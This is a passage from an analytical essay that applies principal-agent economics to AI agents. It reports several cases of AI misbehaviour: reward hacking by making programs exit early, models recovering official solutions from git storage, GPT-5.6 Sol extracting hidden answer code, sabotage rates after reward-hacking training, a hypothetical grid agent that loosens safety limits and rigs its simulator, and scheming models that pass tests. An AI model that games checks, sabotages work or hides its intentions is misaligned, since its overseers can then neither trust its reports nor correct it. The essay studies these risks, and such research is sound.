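Suppose revenue and quality both start at 1 while diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. If the system shifts resources evenly towards revenue and quality, the total rises to its maximum of 20, when all four scores are 5. The proxy, revenue plus quality, is only 10 at this point and can still increase, so the system keeps shifting resources. If no score can fall below zero, it stops when revenue and quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. The total is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

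Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles, every feature missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing feature could still fall, reducing it slightly would free resources for a feature in the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

They then ask when the damage has no limit, meaning that optimisation eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level. This requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Roughly, it is enough that each further unit of a feature brings less benefit for the resources it uses. At least one omitted feature must also be able to fall far enough.

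This argument depends mainly on the competition for resources. If community well-being used nothing that could produce revenue, the system would gain nothing by reducing it. Holmstrom and Milgrom make much the same assumption, that the hours an agent spends on one task are taken from another. How far each feature can fall then determines the size of the loss, which is why the recommendation system in the example does only moderate harm.

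Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to make the robot leave every omitted feature as it found it, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They acknowledge that this is hard when there are many omitted features and nobody has listed them. It can also prevent any improvement. In the example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the available 100, and revenue and quality already use the other 2, so the total would stay at 16.

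The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At each step the designers include the features that would bring the most benefit for the resources they use. Revenue and quality are the right choice at the start, but once all four scores are 5, no feature should take priority and the designers should stop. Each change helps as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the robot can be wasteful, it might destroy most of the diversity for a trivial gain in revenue, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

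In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, but only if the designers can observe diversity and well-being, which they could not put in the proxy, and the robot does not interfere with their attempts to change its goal. The first condition seems reasonable for things that people can recognise but not define, and much less so for a security flaw that nobody has noticed.

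### Cheating by current models

Experiments on small language models show a similar pattern during training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tracked the true reward, which cheating does not raise, while training models with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Cheating began when the true reward levelled off in two models and when it fell in two others. The timing alone doesn't show whether the models began cheating because they could no longer improve honestly, or stopped improving because cheating earned more reward.

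Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real Anthropic coding tasks where these tricks worked. One trick was to make a program exit early with a code that the testing software counted as success.

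The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers had it work on code from their own project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an AI agent. The researchers had deliberately made it easy for the model to discover ways to cheat, so 12% is not an estimate for models that people use. Still, the economic multitask model has no counterpart to this unrewarded misbehavior.

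Models outside such experiments cheat too. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every frontier coding model it tested attempted reward hacking on many problems, even though the researchers had hardened the environment against it. Some models searched the storage behind git, which records successive versions of code, and recovered old entries that often contained the official solution. *EvilGenie* (2025) found much more cheating on ambiguous problems than on clear ones. Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less over time, but the cheating may have moved to harder problems.

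Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software for running AI agents. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

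| How METR scores attempts that involve cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Counting a cheat as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the problem honestly, while counting it as a success gives the same credit for finding the answer key as for doing the work. Leaving these attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR relied instead on other test results from OpenAI and on the general trend, and concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It also warned that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before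 publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

### Remedies for workers and for models

A flat wage works for the programmer because he will work 8 hours anyway. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model's behaviour before reinforcement training. A model trained on a great deal of human writing will usually make some attempt to write decent code, including in parts that no test checks. Developers can preserve more of this tendency by stopping reinforcement training early or by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

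Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, provide a theoretical argument for such restraint. They consider a system that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from a baseline way of behaving),

where a larger λ means more pressure to score well. The baseline is the best the system could do without knowing anything about its environment or its designers' wishes. Suppose several ways of behaving look equally good in this state of ignorance, but some would in fact turn out better than others. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designers can supply about what they want, some proxy and some value of λ will then beat the baseline. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". It doesn't tell a developer how to find the right λ, and the improvement might be very small. As with the flat wage, the developer also gives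 up whatever useful work more pressure would have produced.

Employers can also separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if two workers can divide many small tasks between them, one should take the easily measured tasks with strong incentives, and the other should take the rest with weak ones. An employer could then pay the programmer for his code and pay a colleague a flatter wage to check its security. But some tasks can't be separated, because a worker in a hurry can always take less care over the same piece of work.

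Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, study a possible counterpart, in which a designer gives several copies of one model different reward functions and combines their outputs. They prove that this can produce results that no single reward function would elicit. For example, a designer who wants a reading list on several topics can have each copy cover a different topic and then merge the lists. The reward functions in the paper represent instructions in a prompt, which leave the model unchanged. If a developer instead used rewards to train copies that shared parameters, cheating learned from the coding task could affect the copy that checks security, whereas paying a programmer by results does not change his colleague in this way.

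Employers who cannot measure performance well can also forbid distractions, as in offices that ban personal phone calls. Holmstrom and Milgrom interpret much of the rigidity of bureaucracies this way. A developer can similarly cut off a model's internet access or hide the answers, but someone has to anticipate each way to cheat. In *Coding or Cheating?*, models got into git's storage even after the researchers had hardened the environment.

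Ownership is harder to apply to AI. An employee on commission may wear out his employer's machine, but if he owned it he would bear the loss himself, so the employer could safely give him strong incentives for output as well. There is some evidence for this from fast food. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, the operators of franchised restaurants paid at most 10% of sales in royalties, while the managers of very similar restaurants owned by the chain typically received no explicit incentive pay. With an AI system, as with the photo-tagging software, the closest a developer can come to ownership is to reward final results, such as a company's profits over several years.

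Marklund and colleagues call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes regardless of how the system brought them about. They think such objectives become dangerous in very capable systems. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The danger comes from the agent's competence, because an incompetent agent would probably fail to get any change accepted.

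Their main theorem concerns how much designers would have to tell a highly capable agent to make its proxy safe. The number of bits is at least

(1 / p) × D(v ‖ q).

Here v is the lowest acceptable performance, and q is what the agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary reward, plus an allowance for variation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities. p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. When p is small, no single outcome is likely to be attainable, so designers have to identify many acceptable outcomes so that the agent will have one available.

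Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that designers might need millions or billions of outcomes. These are guesses, and the bound depends heavily on them. If v is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes. This is only a minimum, so the true requirement could be much larger.

The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. People generalise much better than this, and models do too to some extent. Marklund and colleagues argue that even perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes may not help much, because if one outcome is out of reach, similar ones probably are too. They do not settle whether the result applies after training, when a model is no longer explicitly maximising a reward.

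The nearest substitute for ownership may therefore make the problem worse if the system is sufficiently capable. A franchisee can look for better ways to run a restaurant, but he has limited power over the world, and he has ordinary human concerns besides profit. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Marklund and colleagues suggest continuing to revise the objective while the system operates. They leave the question of when this would be enough to future work.

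Other remedies have no close equivalent in employment. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced its other misbehaviour by 75–90%. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, so this remedy leaves the developer with code that doesn't work.

Developers can also choose not to reward something they measure, just as an employer following Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice might count a programmer's output but still pay him a flat wage. METR approves of OpenAI not training Sol on the content of its written reasoning, because this puts less pressure on the model to hide its intentions there. Sol's fairly open cheating reassured METR about OpenAI's ability to detect worse behaviour, and METR said it might worry more about a later model that showed much less open cheating.

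## What principal–agent theory predicts about AI agents

In simple cases, economists can calculate how much a principal loses by relying on an agent she cannot watch. If such calculations applied to AI, they would help show how much people risk by delegating more and more work to AI agents. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Robin Hanson, an economist, disagreed about this in the spring of 2019.

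### Christiano's forecast and Hanson's objection

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, thinks people are more likely to lose influence gradually, and doubts that a malicious AI system will suddenly overpower everyone. The gradual loss would happen because trial and error works well for easily measured goals and badly for others. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but nobody can use this method to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Machine learning makes the campaigner's method much more powerful. It could also make a police force better at lowering the number of reported crimes by suppressing complaints.

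At first people would notice such problems and correct the proxies. Christiano expects these corrections to become too complicated for people to make without AI, and the AI they used would also be pursuing something measurable. People would get richer for a while, and there might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

Christiano also worries about AI systems that seek influence. Developers keep the systems that perform well in training, so a system that seeks influence has a good reason to perform well. He doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, which makes the problem more likely. But developers modify their systems gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough to seek influence effectively. If society came to depend on influence-seeking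 systems, a war or serious cyberattack might set off a series of failures from which it could not recover.

Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, took Christiano to mean that more capable AI agents would collect such large agency rents, and serve people so badly, that people would end up worse off than before. He objected that economists' work on delegation gives no support for losses on this scale. He finds it more plausible that if people get twice as much out of delegation, their agents' rents and the value lost through poor service roughly double too.

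Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, such as noisy results, agents who are difficult to replace and agents who can easily coordinate. According to Hanson, they have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their models usually assume a perfectly rational agent and still produce modest rents.

Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs people to manage the kingdom. He suspects that the child would do better with more capable advisers. He concludes that those who think AI is radically different bear the burden of argument, and mentions that Google Scholar lists 234,000 papers with the keyword "principal-agent". He adds that even a severe problem would not justify trying to solve it long before anyone knows the details. This objection is weaker now that developers have AI agents to study.

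Christiano answered in the comments that economists' models make the principal infinitely smart too. He also changed the example so that the child king suffers when the king next door gets much smarter advisers. Competition between the kingdoms becomes too complicated for the child king to understand, so he has to leave more decisions to his own advisers and can lose influence even if none of them cheats him. Hanson replied that some models pair a less rational principal with a perfectly rational agent and don't show huge additional rents.

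### A worked agency rent

Suppose a salesman can work hard, which is a burden worth 10 to him, or shirk, which costs him nothing. Hard work raises his chance of making a sale from 0.4 to 0.8. His employer sees only whether he made the sale. She can pay him a bonus *w* for a sale, but she cannot fine him for failing. He will work hard only if

0.8*w* − 10 ≥ 0.4*w*,

so the bonus must be at least 25. His expected pay is then 0.8 × 25 = 20. After subtracting the 10 that the work costs him, he has a rent of 10. If she could watch him, she could pay him 10 for working hard and nothing for shirking.

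The rent equals what he could expect to earn by shirking (0.4 × 25 = 10), because the bonus has to make hard work at least as attractive. If shirking led to a sale with probability only 0.2, a bonus of about 16.7 would be enough and the rent would fall to about 3.3.

The rent also depends on the rule against fines. If the employer could pay him 15 for a sale and fine him 10 for a failure, he would earn 10 on average by working hard, just enough to make up for his effort, and nothing by shirking. He would then work hard without any rent. Competition alone would not remove the rent. A rival might offer to work for a bonus of 20, but once hired he would expect 8 from shirking and only 6 from hard work, so he would shirk. Competition would remove the rent if rivals could pay for the job in advance.

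Hanson's term "agency failure" also covers cases where the principal loses value even though the agent earns no rent. Suppose a sale is worth 40 to an employer, and hard work by her salesman adds 16 to her expected revenue and costs him 10. Together they would gain 6 from the hard work, but she would have to pay him 20 to get it, so she pays nothing and lets him shirk.

In these cases, the principal is never worse off than if she had not hired the agent. A model that assumes she understands the bargain perfectly cannot show otherwise, because she can refuse any bargain that would leave her worse off. Christiano's critics and defenders therefore have to consider whether people will understand the bargains they make with AI agents and be able to enforce them.

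### Whether anyone can enforce the bargain

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, gives real examples of Hanson's child monarch in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019). Richard III was the protector of Edward V of England, but deposed him and probably killed him. Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, was ten years old and had reigned for 36 days when his main administrator deposed him. Armstrong argues that economists study settings in which strong institutions punish the worst abuses. We could learn little from their results about powerful AI agents if nobody could punish those agents.

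A list of deposed children does not show that the gap in ability caused their downfall. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that comparing how often advisers deposed child rulers and adult ones would be more informative. Armstrong's point about institutions doesn't depend on the answer, though. The employer in the example has to be able to withhold the bonus when there is no sale. If the salesman can take the 25 anyway, he has no reason to work hard.

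### What the models assume

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) asked Christiano whether his forecast implied enormous rents. He said it did not. AI systems might collect ordinary rents while people became richer in absolute terms, much as Americans can gain from a richer China. But the AI systems would also gain influence, and people care about their share of influence over the future. People would be worse off in absolute terms only if the two sides came into conflict. Carlier and Davidson compare this to a worker who buys a gun with his wages and later shoots his employer, which harms the employer but is not an agency rent.

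This answers Hanson's objection as he stated it, although Carlier and Davidson concede that Christiano's post was unclear and that Hanson's reading of it was reasonable. They also report a doubt from Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI risk. Garfinkel argues that people seem to have relied on more and more proxies since the industrial revolution and pursued them harder, yet things have been getting better.

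Carlier and Davidson then consider an older fear, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that one extremely capable system will pursue a simple goal in a disastrous way its designers did not foresee. Economists' models of delegation ought to be more relevant here, because the harm happens while the system is doing its job, but these models nearly always assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent.

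Suppose the salesman can also fake a sale, which costs him nothing but exposes his employer to 1,000 in damages. She doesn't know this is possible, so she offers the same bonus of 25. Faking earns him 25 for certain, while honest hard work leaves him with 10 on average, so he fakes the sale. Daniel Garrett, an economist whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, gave a similar example of a machine that is rewarded for reducing carbon dioxide and finds a way to do it that kills everyone. He suggested that economists rarely study such cases because the conclusion follows so immediately.

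The damages of 1,000 are assumed, and anyone who models an AI accident also has to assume how much damage the AI system could do. Designers cannot use such a model to find out whether they have overlooked something. A rent can also be a poor measure of harm, since the salesman in the example gains 25 while his employer loses more than 1,000. The principal's loss in an AI accident could be enormous even if the AI agent gained little, although Carlier and Davidson say the accident scenario involves very high rents.

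Principals do sometimes overlook what their AI agents can do, as OpenAI's engineers did until their audit in July 2026.

Economists also rarely study principals who are less capable than their agents. When they limit someone's reasoning, they usually limit the agent's, for instance to study the mistakes individuals make when dealing with a firm. After a search they call extensive, which included asking several contract theorists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers with a principal less rational than the agent. They did not otherwise describe their search, so it is hard to judge what they might have missed. Hanson may be right that the existing models of this kind show no huge rents, but two papers would be very little evidence either way.

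Small changes in the assumptions can also reverse the result. Suppose an AI agent replaces the salesman and makes a sale 90% of the time with effort and 80% of the time without. If effort costs it 10, the bonus must be 100 and the rent is 80. If effort costs it only 1, the bonus is 10 and the rent is 8, which is less than the human salesman's. If effort costs 10 but a sale is worth less than 900 to the employer, she will accept careless work and pay nothing, so there is no rent. Greater ability can therefore raise the rent, lower it or remove it, which is a problem for anyone who expects rents to explode or to grow in proportion to the activity.

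Carlier and Davidson agree with Armstrong that most models assume enforceable contracts. They consider that assumption reasonable as long as AI agents are about as smart as people, or people can use powerful AI to enforce the rules. They also argue that people would promptly stop using AI agents whose contracts they could not enforce. This seems doubtful because, as a reader objected, people might carry on if the losses were small compared with the benefits, or a deceptive system might keep them from noticing the problem in time.

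Economists have also studied contracts that hold without a court because both sides want to keep dealing with each other. Carlier and Davidson doubt that such contracts would work with AI agents too powerful for the police and military to control. Such an agent could copy itself to get a job done or cooperate with other AI agents, so it would gain little from dealing with people again.

Developers can't reliably choose an AI agent's goals, since training can produce dispositions that nobody chose. This weakens another reader's argument that enforcement is irrelevant because people will set the agent's goals directly instead of signing a contract with it.

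### Hanson's reply

In the comments on the review, Hanson denied having said that the economic literature was strong evidence against Christiano's forecast, and repeated that he had made a claim about the burden of argument. He dismissed the complaints about brittle and limited models because people can make them about any theory. He argued that if principals often overlook what their agents can do, economists would have plenty of reason to model it, so people who consider this central to AI risk should build such models themselves. He added that a model can be useful even if its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions, as with supply and demand.

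Carlier and Davidson answered that the economists they had spoken to thought one learns little from models of unawareness, though other economists might disagree. They accepted that the accident scenario involves unawareness on a very different scale from ordinary human cases, and that this counts against the scenario to some extent. But they thought such unawareness followed fairly naturally from a sudden and massive gap in intelligence.

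Hanson is right that sensitivity to assumptions is a common weakness of theories, but the objection about the principal's knowledge is more specific. Economists who assume that the employer knows all the salesman's options cannot learn from their model what happens to an employer who doesn't, however many papers share the assumption. The size of the literature therefore gives Hanson little reason to put the burden of argument on Christiano. It doesn't support Christiano's forecast either, so he needs other evidence, such as studies of how AI systems behave as they become more capable.

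### What the theory can still do

Carlier and Davidson think economists could usefully estimate the rents AI agents might earn. Hanson and Christiano both expect most of the wealth AI produces to go to its owners unless AI systems earn rents. If those rents are close to zero, AI systems probably won't gain much influence in the way Christiano describes.

More complex tasks are harder to monitor, which tends to raise rents. Competition could lower them, and Carlier and Davidson expect more of it among AI agents because copying an AI system is much easier than training another worker. But copying may help less than this suggests, because if one AI agent would shirk when offered a bonus of 20, an exact copy would too. A principal would gain more from choosing between different systems, because she could pick the one with the smallest incentive problem.

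Economists would also have to decide what an AI agent earns, since it will probably not receive a wage. Carlier and Davidson suggest computing power that the agent could use for its own purposes, and think the principal–agent models would need little change. But they note that an agent might be unable to keep its rents for later if its operators switch it off after each task.

The cost of effort is just as hard to apply to AI agents. The salesman would rather be at home, but an AI agent doesn't get tired. If its cost of effort is zero, the calculation gives a bonus of zero and a rent of zero. There would be a rent only if the agent had to give up something else it was disposed to pursue, and economists cannot work out from theory how strong such dispositions are.

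Some economists leave out wages and study how a principal should restrict the agent's choices. The equivalent for AI is confining a system to approved actions. Carlier and Davidson expect little help from these models, because the economists assume that the restrictions hold, and whether they would hold for a powerful AI system is the main uncertainty.

### What agency law adds

Lawyers have their own theory of agency, which concerns people who act on someone else's behalf and under that person's control. In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, combines it with the economic theory. He acknowledges an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents in the legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Kolt therefore borrows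 the law's concepts without claiming that its rules already apply to AI agents.

He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. An economist would worry that the agent will know things the user doesn't. A lawyer would also ask what the user has authorised. The instruction doesn't make clear whether the agent may use any platform it likes, when it must ask for consent, or whether it may pass work on to others.

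Under agency law, an agent may normally appoint a subagent only if he reasonably believes that the principal consents, or if he has to protect her interests in an emergency and cannot reach her. Kolt thinks lawyers might be able to adapt this rule to AI agents that create other AI agents. They would still have to decide whether a subagent must disclose what it knows to the human principal or only to the AI agent that created it.

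Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work well. Performance pay relies on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. Developers might be able to build AI agents that care about their own money, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Kolt also thinks that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, not motivation. For example, a bonus would not help a customer service agent that misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar situation.

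This is a sensible reason to be wary of replacing wages with computing power, as Carlier and Davidson suggest. But the distinction between motivation and competence leaves out some of the most worrying behaviour. A coding model that finds the official solution in git's storage has learned to do something that scores well. It is not obviously too incompetent to do what its user wants, and it is not saving itself effort as a lazy employee would.

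AI agents are hard to monitor because they can work faster than people and on a much larger scale. Kolt also cites Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who note that human supervisors are supposed to check systems designed to outperform humans. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they might fail in the same ways, and the damage would be greater if people had come to rely on them. When monitoring does find a problem, somebody still has to act on it, and Kolt sees no clear way to impose fines or social disapproval on an AI agent.

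He proposes three principles in response. The first, inclusivity, is that AI agents should serve the interests of society as well as those of their users. The second, visibility, is that more information should be available about how developers build AI agents and how the agents operate. The third, liability, means deciding who among the people that design, operate and use an AI agent should pay for the harm it causes. Liability avoids the difficulty of punishing software, since courts can fine a company. It gives the company a reason to look for dangers, but does not ensure that the company finds them all in time.

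### The case for using the theory

Rauba and colleagues are much more optimistic about economic remedies. They recommend mechanism design, in which a designer starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that would lead self-interested people to produce it. The designer can restrict which outcomes are possible or attach payments and penalties to them.

Rauba and colleagues give the example of a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard a miner works. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one third to two thirds, and otherwise the find is worth $500. On a fixed wage the miner shirks, so the owner's expected profit is $1,000. In the example, she offers a $100 bonus for a $2,000 find, which raises her expected profit to about $1,433. Because they put the cost of hard work at only 10, a $30 bonus would have been enough, and her expected profit would have been about $1,480.

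They apply the same reasoning to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with its principal's. They classify a model that is already misbehaving and hiding it as a case of moral hazard, and a model that behaves well to gain trust and autonomy it can use later as a case of adverse selection. The second model is hiding what type of system it is, much as the seller of a bad used car hides the car's condition. They treat public release as equivalent to signing the contract. Before release, the developer needs tests that distinguish robust from superficial good behaviour, although a scheming model that recognises a test may still pass it. After release, the developer needs better monitoring or feedback based on results.

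Rauba and colleagues consider the objection that even people do not behave like the rational agents of economic theory. They reply that developers explicitly train AI agents to optimise an objective, so the assumption may fit AI agents better than people. An older experiment by Phelps and Ranson (2023) complicates this. They gave two OpenAI models a simple online shopping task, and both overrode their principal's objectives. GPT-3.5 responded in a more nuanced way to changes in who knew what, whereas the later GPT-4 kept more rigidly to its earlier alignment, even though a rational agent would normally take account of what its principal can see. The models are very old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that a more capable model need not behave more like a rational agent.

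Another objection is that better technology will let principals see everything. Rauba and colleagues reply that monitoring is likely to remain costly, and that it becomes impractical for a person once checking the work takes longer than doing it. An AI supervisor can run for longer than a person, but it can read only a limited amount of text at once, and having it read everything its subordinates had read would defeat the purpose of dividing the job. This is a good argument against complete monitoring, but partial monitoring may still be worthwhile. In the salesman's case, a check that halved a shirker's chance of collecting the bonus, without affecting an honest worker's, would cut the rent by two thirds.

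Rauba and colleagues have less to offer on whether anyone can design mechanisms that work on AI agents. They answer that designers can restrict outcomes and provide incentives, but this only describes mechanism design and doesn't show that it would work. A designer would still need to know which outcomes to rule out and have something to offer that the AI agent wants. They also say that custom rewards in training have not stopped models from developing goals of self-preservation. They leave the choice of mechanisms to future research and suggest studying reputation systems, tournaments, internal prediction markets and audits that start when a system behaves unusually.

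## Whether market prices restrain misaligned AI agents

The market might restrain an AI agent even if a firm has nothing to offer that would make it behave well. An agent that spends computing time on an unauthorised task leaves less for the work that earns money. As that work becomes scarcer, each extra hour of it is worth more.

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models this idea mathematically. Gabor Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, but the views in the paper are his own. In his model, prices discourage misbehaviour, but less effectively when misbehaviour at many firms endangers the whole economy.

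### The agent's choice

Each firm in the model has a fixed amount of computing capacity, A. Its AI agent diverts an amount b to an unauthorised task and spends the rest on useful work. The unauthorised task earns a proxy score, such as credit for passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The owner knows about this temptation but can't control how the agent uses the capacity. The agent chooses b to maximise

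m × Π(A − b) + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀).

Π(A − b) is the firm's profit from the useful work. The owners can expect to keep a share m of that profit, which allows for losses that might hit the whole economy. The rest of the formula is the proxy score. The weight ψ measures how much the score matters to the agent, and the offset b₀ determines how quickly further diversion becomes less rewarding.

If the agent diverts anything, it stops when one more unit would add as much to its score as it takes away from expected profit:

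m × Πₐ = ψ / (b₀ + b).

Πₐ is the marginal profit, meaning the extra profit from one more unit of useful work.

Suppose the weight is 4, the offset is 1 and the owners expect to keep all the profit. At a marginal profit of 2, the agent diverts 1 unit, because 4 / (1 + 1) = 2. If the marginal profit rises to 2.5, it diverts 0.6 units. If the owners then face a 40% chance of losing half of all income, their expected share falls to 80%. Useful work is again worth 2 to the agent (0.8 × 2.5), so it goes back to diverting 1 unit. This example holds prices fixed at each step, whereas in Pinter's model prices, diversion and risk all adjust to one another.

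If the agent faced no risk of loss and its marginal profit were 4 or more, it would divert nothing. An AI agent can therefore have a misaligned objective without acting on it.

Market prices can restrain an agent only if it gives some weight to profit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot maximised only its proxy and drove everything else to its lowest level, and no change in wages would have stopped it. Pinter suggests that an agent might value revenue because it pays for the agent's computing budget. This is plausible for some systems, but the model assumes it.

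### Wages and shared risk

The market restrains AI agents through wages. If AI agents at software firms divert more capacity, the firms have less use for human engineers. The number of engineers is fixed in the model, so their wage falls until firms want to employ them all again. The lower wage makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which discourages further diversion.

Useful work would become more valuable even if wages didn't change, because a firm gains more from each extra unit when it has less. With the figures from one of Pinter's examples, halving the useful work raises the marginal profit by 59% if wages stay the same and by 74% if wages fall at every firm. Most of the restraint in that example comes from diminishing returns inside the firm, and the rest from the market.

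The wage effect weakens as AI takes over more human tasks, but this doesn't necessarily increase diversion. In another of Pinter's examples, the share of tasks that require people falls from 65% to 55%. Wages fall by 11%, but diversion also falls, from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6%, because useful AI work has become more valuable. The example assumes that firms don't install more capacity in response.

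Shared risk weakens the restraint from market prices. Pinter assumes that more diversion across the economy makes a common loss more likely, since AI agents can damage other firms' systems, as they did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The loss destroys part of everyone's income but does not change the proxy scores. A coding agent gets credit for passing its test today even if the firm later loses the revenue. As the risk grows, useful work therefore becomes less attractive to the agent relative to the score.

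This effect disappears if a loss reduces the score in the same proportion as profit. It also disappears if the agents ignore the risk. They would then divert less than in Pinter's model, but their diversion would still endanger everyone else.

Pinter also considers a single provider whose system directs the AI agents at many firms. Such a system would take into account that diversion lowers its clients' wage bills, which makes diversion more attractive, and that it endangers their profits, which makes it less attractive. Concentration could therefore increase or reduce diversion.

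### Why there can be two equilibria

AI agents' expectations about diversion elsewhere can be self-fulfilling. If they expect little, they also expect firms to keep most of their profits, so useful work seems worth doing and they divert little themselves. If they expect a lot, a common loss looks likely and useful work seems hardly worth doing, so they divert a lot.

In Pinter's main example, the agents may end up diverting about 3% of capacity or about 87%. By his formula, the chance of a common loss is roughly 14% in the first case and 99% in the second. A third equilibrium, at 35%, is unstable because agents that expected slightly more diversion than this would divert more still.

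Raising the weight on the score in the agents' objective by only about a fifth eliminates the better outcome, leaving the equilibrium with high diversion. Restoring the old weight would make the better outcome possible again, but might not bring it back, because expectations could still favor the worse one.

However, the example needs the extreme assumption that a common loss destroys 99% of output. Pinter proves that there is only one equilibrium if the risk responds weakly enough to diversion or the loss is small enough. He doesn't model how expectations change over time, so the example shows that a bad outcome could sustain itself but not how an economy would get there.

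### Investment and verification

An owner who installs more AI capacity treats wages and the risk of a common loss as given, because one firm is too small to affect them. When all owners invest, wages rise, useful work becomes less profitable and the agents divert more of the new capacity. The diversion raises the risk of a common loss for everyone, which encourages still more diversion. These costs fall partly on others, so firms invest too much. In one example, each firm installs 1 unit of capacity, while 0.86 would be best for human welfare.

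Pinter reverses this result with two sectors, software and consumer devices, whose products people use together. When device makers install more AI capacity, they produce more devices, software becomes relatively scarce, and its price rises. The software agents then have more reason to do useful work. In the example, the software agents divert 61% of their capacity and the device agents only 0.25%, so the improvement in software outweighs the extra diversion in devices. Firms invest too little in devices and too much in software.

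A small tax on AI capacity in software therefore raises welfare in the example, while the same tax on devices lowers it. Taxing both raises welfare, but by less than taxing software alone. Pinter tried 27 combinations of score weights. Expanding device capacity raised welfare in 25 of them but reduced total diversion in only 14. The result disappears if customers can easily substitute one product for the other. To set different taxes for the two industries, a regulator would need to know a lot about both, and Pinter says it would take precise calibration.

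Owners in the model can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder to earn credit for bad code. Verification reduces diversion, but each owner calculates its benefit at current wages. When every firm verifies more, they all want more engineers, so wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable than each owner expected. The firms lose part of the gain but still pay the full cost of the tests. Without common risk, owners would therefore spend slightly too much on verification. If there is common risk, extra verification also protects other firms, so owners could spend either too much or too little.

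Moving a little money from new capacity to verification raises welfare under the model's conditions. It lowers diversion and the risk of a common loss without reducing useful output. This finding seems more useful for policy than the warning about wages, because developers and regulators often have to choose between more computing power and better checks.

### Estimates from language models

To find plausible values for his model, Pinter asked four language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) about an imaginary economy of 10,000 software firms. He collected three answers under each model's name. The questions included how much capacity AI agents would divert without a common risk, how likely a common loss would be if they diverted 10%, and how much income people would keep after such a loss.

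The central answers imply a single equilibrium in which the agents divert 1.0% to 6.6% of capacity and the chance of a common loss is 0.1% to 1.3% a year. Shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

This is weak evidence that diversion is low, because the language models supplied the low figures. When asked about diversion without common risk, they gave answers of about 1% to 6.5%, which the calculation barely changed. The answers also used different definitions of diversion, with some covering cheating on tests inside a firm and others covering actions that affect shared systems. Pinter couldn't verify the exact versions of the models, and he had to assume other important values, including the offset. The twelve answers are also far from independent, because they came from four models that probably learned from much of the same text.

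Two of the models' less favourable scenarios had a 68% and an 83% chance of a common loss. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory and suggests measuring how much capacity AI agents actually divert and how they respond to prices.

### When competition changes the objective

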